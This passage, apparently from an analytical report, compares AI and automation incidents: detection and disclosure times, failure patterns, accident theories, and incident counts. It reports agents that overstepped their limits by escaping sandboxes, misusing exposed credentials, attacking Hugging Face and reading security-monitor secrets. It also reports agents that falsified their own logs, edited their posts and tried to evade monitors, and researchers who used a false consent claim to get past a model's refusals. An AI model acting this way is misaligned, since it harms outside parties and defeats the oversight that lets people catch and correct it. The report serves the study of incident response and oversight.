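| Medicare portal, 2026 | An agent searching the web would keep to public data | OpenAI staff saw other agents get forbidden internet access in May | OpenAI |

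The time before anyone noticed the harmful or unauthorised events ranged from seconds to about three years. The intervals in the next table begin at the start of each event.

| Case | Who noticed first | Time to detection | Time to disclosure | Who investigated |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tay | Twitter users | Under 1 day | Under 1 day | Microsoft |
| Uber | The operator | Immediate | About 1 day; full findings after 20 months | NTSB |
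| Cruise | Cruise staff | Hours | 1 day on video; about 30 days in writing | A law firm that Cruise hired; state and federal authorities |
| Sepsis alarm | University of Michigan researchers | About 3 years | About 3 years | The same researchers |
| Bing in India | A user | 86 days from her complaint to Microsoft's first limits | About 18 months for the skipped review | No official inquiry known |
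| GPT-4o update | Users and OpenAI | 3 days | 5 days | OpenAI |
| Zurich experiment | Moderators, once the researchers told them | 3 to 5 months | 5 to 6 months | The university |
| Hugging Face | Hugging Face | 2 days; 9 for OpenAI | 5 days; 10 for OpenAI | OpenAI; METR and Redwood on limited terms |
| Anthropic and Irregular | Anthropic, in old records | 84 to 113 days | 91 to 120 days | The two companies |
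| AISI | AISI's security team | 3 days | Under 6 weeks | AISI |
| Trajectory Labs | Epoch AI | Same day | 1 day, to Epoch | Trajectory Labs and Epoch AI |
| Medicare portal | OpenAI, in old records | 54 days | 84 days until the agency saw OpenAI's email; 97 to the public | OpenAI; a government review; a parliamentary inquiry |

These figures depend heavily on which event they are counted from. OpenAI disclosed its part in the Hugging Face attack 10 days after the break-in began, but 70 days after an agent left the first note for other agents. OpenAI's agents had also misused Hugging Face accounts before the July attack. OpenAI says in its technical report that on 13 May an agent in training used a Hugging Face credential that its owner had left exposed online. On 26 May, agents in another run used six such credentials, though OpenAI found no evidence connecting that run with the July attack.

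Detecting a problem quickly also doesn't guarantee stopping it quickly. On 20 September, an OpenAI model in training bypassed its network restrictions and contacted an outside chatbot. According to Tom's Hardware's *OpenAI and Anthropic are reportedly investigating tens of thousands of AI security incidents*, monitoring raised an alert within 15 minutes and a person acknowledged it three minutes later. But the automatic stop failed, and the run continued for another two and a half hours until engineers ended it manually. That was faster than in July, when OpenAI took about five and a half hours to begin stopping its runs. AISI stopped all of its runs within an hour of its alert.

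The Uber crash is the only case in which a public body with no part in the failure published a full account of the cause. In most of the other cases, the organisation responsible either investigated itself or decided what outsiders could examine. AISI was at least working with METR on the scope of an independent examination, according to Logan Kelly of the software vendor Waxell.

### Four possible patterns

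| Case | Warning reached people with no duty or power to stop | Safeguard removed and not adequately replaced | Outsiders or a later audit found it | Responsibility divided between organisations |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tay | No | No | Yes | No |
| Uber | No | Yes | No | Yes |
| Cruise | Partly | Partly | No | No |
| Sepsis alarm | No | No | Yes | Yes |
| Bing in India | Yes | No | Yes | Yes |
| GPT-4o update | Yes | No | Partly | No |
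| Zurich experiment | Yes | Partly | No | Yes |
| Hugging Face | Partly | Yes | Yes | No |
| Anthropic and Irregular | No | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| AISI | No | Yes | No | No |
| Trajectory Labs | No | No | Yes | No |
| Medicare portal | No | Yes | Yes | No |

**Warnings and the power to stop.** Some warnings reached people who could do nothing about them, including the customer service representative who read the Indian complaint, the testers of GPT-4o and the Zurich ethics committee. If most warnings had gone to people like these, companies could fix the problem by giving them more authority. Cruise is a partial case, since many employees knew about the dragging but the paralegal writing the crash report did not, and this affected only what happened after the crash.

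The cases where people already had the authority to act are at least as important. Uber's supervisors could watch the videos and dismiss operators. AISI and Trajectory Labs controlled their own tests and could have reconsidered them after OpenAI's disclosure. At OpenAI, the team that saw forbidden internet access in May may have had no power over the runs, but someone had the power to keep the tests closed on 7 July. More authority would probably have helped in three or four of the twelve cases. In the others, people had enough authority but needed a rule for when to use it.

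**Removed safeguards.** All five clear cases were tests, and in four of them the team thought something else would do the removed safeguard's job. Uber relied on the operator, OpenAI relied on a sandbox in its hacking test, and Anthropic and Irregular relied on a network they believed was offline. AISI expected its agents to keep to their task. The teams' mistake was trusting these substitutes without checking whether they worked under the new conditions.

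Safeguards were only partly removed in the Cruise case, because the company had taken out the operator with the state's permission and kept remote staff. The Zurich experiment is also a partial case, because the researchers' false claim of consent presumably got them past a model's refusals. But nobody had removed safeguards from the sepsis alarm or the GPT-4o update, and Trajectory Labs' agents reportedly ran with their normal safeguards on. Leaving production safeguards on during tests would therefore not have prevented every failure, or even every failure involving agents.

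**Discovery from outside.** This is the most common of the four patterns, with seven clear cases. Some of these discoveries led to others. Hugging Face detected the attack on its own servers and disclosed it, which helped OpenAI recognise its agents' work four days later. OpenAI's disclosure then led Anthropic to search its records, and OpenAI's own search turned up the Medicare breach. If Hugging Face had missed the attack, these incidents might have stayed hidden much longer. AISI is the clearest exception, because its own security team noticed the problem within three days. Cruise also knew about its car's second movement long before the public did.

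Responsibility was divided in all three of these cases. Federal and state authorities each regulated part of Uber's test. Epic supplied the sepsis alarm, while hospitals decided whether to check it. The division between Anthropic and Irregular was more direct because it concerned a single check.

However, seven of the cases involved no such division, and some of the same confusion arose inside a single company. At OpenAI, the leaders handling the July outage did not know what another team had seen in May. At Cruise, one part of the company had information that another part was responsible for reporting. Oversight depends on whether a particular person has to make each check, which can be unclear with one organisation or several.

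### Normalised deviance or a normal accident

The sociology of accidents offers a deeper explanation. Diane Vaughan's *The Challenger Launch Decision* (1996) examines why NASA launched a space shuttle in 1986 with a type of booster seal that hot gas had damaged on earlier flights. Those shuttles had come back safely, so engineers and managers gradually came to see the damage as normal and the risk as acceptable, and nobody had to break a rule to launch. Vaughan called this the normalisation of deviance.

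Charles Perrow's *Normal Accidents* (1984) puts more weight on the technology. In a complex system, parts affect one another in ways that nobody planned and operators cannot easily see. In a tightly coupled system, one event leads to the next before anyone can intervene. Perrow argued that some accidents are unavoidable where both conditions hold, and that extra safety devices can make matters worse by adding complexity.

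Normalization of deviance predicts that people noticed earlier problems and accepted them, while normal accident theory predicts that the failure surprised even people who were paying attention.

AISI's case fits Vaughan's theory best. AISI had judged open internet access acceptable with earlier models and did not reconsider soon enough when it moved to more capable ones. Uber's case also fits, because its supervisors knew that operators used their phones but treated each violation as one employee's misconduct and kept the arrangement that made inattention likely. Trajectory Labs is a weaker example because it continued its experiment for only days after its restrictions began to fail, which left little time for standards to drift.

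The Cruise dragging is closer to a normal accident, because another driver's collision, a software misclassification and a manoeuvre meant for safety combined in a way nobody had planned. The GPT-4o update meets only one of Perrow's conditions. Several changes that had each looked beneficial interacted in a way OpenAI had not expected, but the system was loosely coupled, because OpenAI could restore the old version in about a day.

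Both theories help explain the Hugging Face case. OpenAI had long regarded reward hacking as a common problem, and says that finding shortcuts can even be desirable, which makes the boundary hard to draw in training. Staff could easily have become used to agents probing their surroundings. But Vaughan's theory requires people to see the warning signs, and the leaders responsible for incident response apparently had not. The gap between OpenAI's teams better fits what Vaughan separately called structural secrecy, the way an organisation's divisions can keep its members from seeing how serious a problem is.

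Perrow's warning about safety devices also applies. OpenAI had set up the package server partly to reduce its agents' direct contact with the internet, and the agents used it to communicate and get out. When they later took over part of OpenAI's systems, they could read secrets, including credentials for the company's security monitoring tool, according to Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026).

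As its title suggests, IANS Research's *OpenAI's Postmortem Recasts the Hugging Face Breach as an Incident Response Failure* (2026) emphasizes OpenAI's handling of the warnings. That emphasis is hard to reconcile with a pure normal accident, because a company can respond badly only to something it has a chance to notice. Perrow's theory helps explain how the system could fail, and Vaughan's is more useful for explaining why the tests continued.

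The choice of theory affects the remedy. If normalisation explains the failures, the remedy is to have someone outside the team ask, at fixed times and whenever the model changes, whether an accepted risk is still acceptable. Perrow's theory is a reason to build simpler and more separate systems, such as runs that share no server, so that one failure cannot spread. A company that only added monitors might end up with neither outside review nor simpler, more separate systems.

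About half of the cases fit neither theory well. The Zurich researchers knowingly broke the forum's rules. Microsoft reportedly skipped a required review, but there is no evidence that it had gradually come to treat skipping reviews as normal. The open connection on Irregular's network was a simple mistake. Doctors could not have grown used to the sepsis alarm's missed cases, because they could not see them.

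### Differences that matter for prevention

**Visible and silent failures.** When a failure was plain to see, as with Tay, Uber and GPT-4o, people noticed it within three days. The Medicare breach went unnoticed for 54 days, Anthropic's intrusions for about three months and the sepsis alarm's failure for about three years. Reporting deadlines would not have shortened those delays, because someone had to look for the failures before anyone could report them.

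A binding approval rule might have stopped the Indian test and the Zurich experiment, but not the GPT-4o update, which had completed its full review. No organisation has described an independent review conducted beforehand for the agents that attacked outsiders, so a review process may not have existed in those cases.

**Error and concealment.** Anthropic and AISI disclosed mistakes that no outsider had publicly identified. The Zurich researchers made deception part of their method. Cruise is harder to classify because its lawyers' findings and its later admission support different conclusions. Honesty did not make discovery faster, as Anthropic's three-month delay shows. Better monitoring could shorten such a delay, but it does little when people already know about a problem and keep quiet. Legal duties and whistleblower protections are more useful in those cases.

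The systems differed in whether they looked for ways around their restrictions. Uber's software did not, so its fault was gone once engineers had corrected the one-second pause. OpenAI's agents found another way out the day after their tests resumed, and Trajectory Labs' agents got past several new restrictions in turn. A team that fixes one weakness in an agent's containment has therefore learned little about the others.

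Agents can also interfere with the evidence. The law firm Lowenstein Sandler points to the AISI agent that edited its public posts after someone challenged it, and advises organisations to keep independent logs that an agent cannot change. The sepsis alarm did not require this precaution because its old scores stayed in the patients' records, where researchers could check them.

Not all agents behave this way. OpenAI found that some of its agents refused to join the attack on Hugging Face after seeing it on the message board. Hindustan Times reports that in the fourth incident Anthropic disclosed, an early version of Claude Opus 4.6 read a user's personal information after its attempts to abort had failed. Giving agents a reliable way to stop would be an easy improvement, though it would not restrain an agent that did not try to stop.

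### Wider counts of incidents

Larger collections of incidents can help test whether these cases are unusual, but their scopes differ. METR's *Documented AI Agent Incidents* lists 44 incidents in which agents acted clearly against their users' intentions. METR collected them for a pilot study of four developers' internal agents in early 2026. In 25 incidents the agent both exceeded its task and tried to conceal something, and in five it took steps that could have fooled a user even on closer review.

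METR found no agent among the 44 that had effectively disabled a monitor or erased evidence from its logs, so ordinary monitoring could have caught them all. This supports the view that many agent incidents happen because nobody is monitoring the agents. But METR assembled the original collection before July, when OpenAI's agents put false entries into their own records, so its conclusion may already be too optimistic for newer models.

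The sources of the 44 incidents are uneven:

- METR chose 18 from its own tests because they seemed the most interesting; it had found more than 100 solutions that involved cheating.
- Anthropic's published safety reports supplied 21.
- An OpenAI blog post supplied three.
- Companies shared two anonymously.

Anthropic's reports account for almost half the list. Its models may misbehave more often than others, or the company may just publish more. The severity scores also warrant some caution, because METR used Claude Opus 4.7 to rank incidents within each severity level, and seven of the incidents involved that model.

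METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)*, the study for which METR gathered these incidents, describes further limits. A company could leave the study without the public finding out, and it could remove or anonymise its own non-public information. METR also left out some unflattering claims that it considered neither solidly defensible nor particularly relevant. METR disclosed these limits, but readers cannot tell how different a full account would be.

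Manifold Security's ledger is more useful for checking delays. By 30 October 2026 it listed 59 publicly reported incidents in which agents did something harmful that their operators did not intend, according to IT Brew's *What does good rogue agent disclosure etiquette look like?*. The median time from an agent's first action to disclosure was 70 days. Disclosure was faster than that in the Hugging Face and AISI cases and slower in the Medicare and Anthropic cases. The ledger probably includes some of these cases, so it is not independent confirmation. Manifold also sells security products, so it benefits commercially from a long list of failures.

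Companies fully disclosed the root cause in about 14 of the 59 incidents in Manifold's ledger (24%), and gave the exact model and version in about seven (12%). For most of the incidents, outsiders know too little to tell whether anyone ignored a warning or who was responsible for the missing check.

The AI Incident Database is much larger and less specific. Its numbering had reached 1697 by 21 September 2026. Many of its newest entries were about people misusing technology that worked as intended, such as police officers who used licence-plate readers to track women they knew. One entry added that month was about an arrest in 2022, so the date an entry appears is a poor guide to when the incident happened. The database is useful for finding press reports of harm, but it cannot be used to measure how often developers lose control of experimental systems.

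The choice of definition can greatly change the total. The Centre for Long-Term Resilience, a British research organisation, counted 11.3 loss-of-control incidents a day in the 30 days to 7 August 2026, or about 339 in all, according to Hindustan Times. Manifold found 59 in 15 months. Enkrypt AI, another security vendor, separates real harm from researchers' demonstrations in its *Agent Incident Registry* because it considers a total combining them meaningless. This seems right, since an attack that a researcher stages in a sealed laboratory shows something about what agents can do but not how well companies supervise them.

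### Incidents that nobody can count

These collections include only incidents that somebody noticed and disclosed, which may be a tiny share of the total. Mills (2026), citing unnamed sources, reported in *Scoop* that in September 2026 OpenAI, Anthropic and outside researchers were examining tens of thousands of episodes, including escapes from sandboxes and attempts to avoid monitors. If there were at least 20,000 episodes, Manifold's 59 incidents would equal at most 0.3% of that number.

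That comparison exaggerates the number of serious failures. Many of the episodes were unsuccessful attempts, most caused no known harm, and some came from tests meant to provoke bad behaviour. For example, Anthropic reported that Claude Opus 5.5 tried to escape its sandbox in 1.5% of runs in an experiment where it had no other way to complete the task. At that rate, 200,000 such runs would produce 3,000 attempts without affecting anyone outside the experiment.

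Some kinds of incident are also more likely to be disclosed than others. Hugging Face was a capable company that monitored its own servers, so an intrusion there was likely to be discovered, while one at a small business might never be. A developer that keeps complete records and searches them will find more incidents than one that does neither, and may look worse as a result. A rising count can mean that agents are misbehaving more, that people are using more of them, or that developers have started looking. OraCore's *Rogue AI Incidents 2025–2026* describes a count of 698 cases based on transcripts that users had posted on X. People are more likely to post a strange conversation than a dull one, so such a count is weak evidence of how often agents misbehave in ordinary use.

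The twelve cases share a weakness as evidence, because they are known mainly through unusually good records or unusually visible consequences. A run that an engineer stopped at the first sign of trouble rarely leads to a public report. This also limits what can be concluded from the four patterns. Responsibility was divided between organisations in five of the twelve failures, for example, but it may be divided just as often in tests that go well. The cases can show how divided responsibility allowed a particular mistake, but showing that it raises the risk would require knowing how often responsibility is divided in successful tests.

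*Incident Analysis for AI Agents* (2025) points out that existing reporting relies largely on public information and therefore omits an agent's reasoning. It recommends that developers keep activity logs and details of the agent's tools for investigators. These records would help explain an agent's actions, but they would be less useful for explaining why a manager decided to restart a test. Investigators would need interviews and internal messages to understand that decision.

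A group of more than 120 organisations, including Nvidia and Cisco, has proposed a common reporting scheme under which members would disclose certain mishaps and preserve detailed records, according to Axios' *Tech companies propose tracking rogue AI agents* (2026). This could make reports easier to compare, but it would not produce a reliable rate of mishaps unless members also reported how many runs they conducted. Careless companies could also choose not to join. METR's proposal that developers log every clear case of misbehaviour would go further if outsiders could check a random sample of all runs, including those in which the developer had found nothing wrong.
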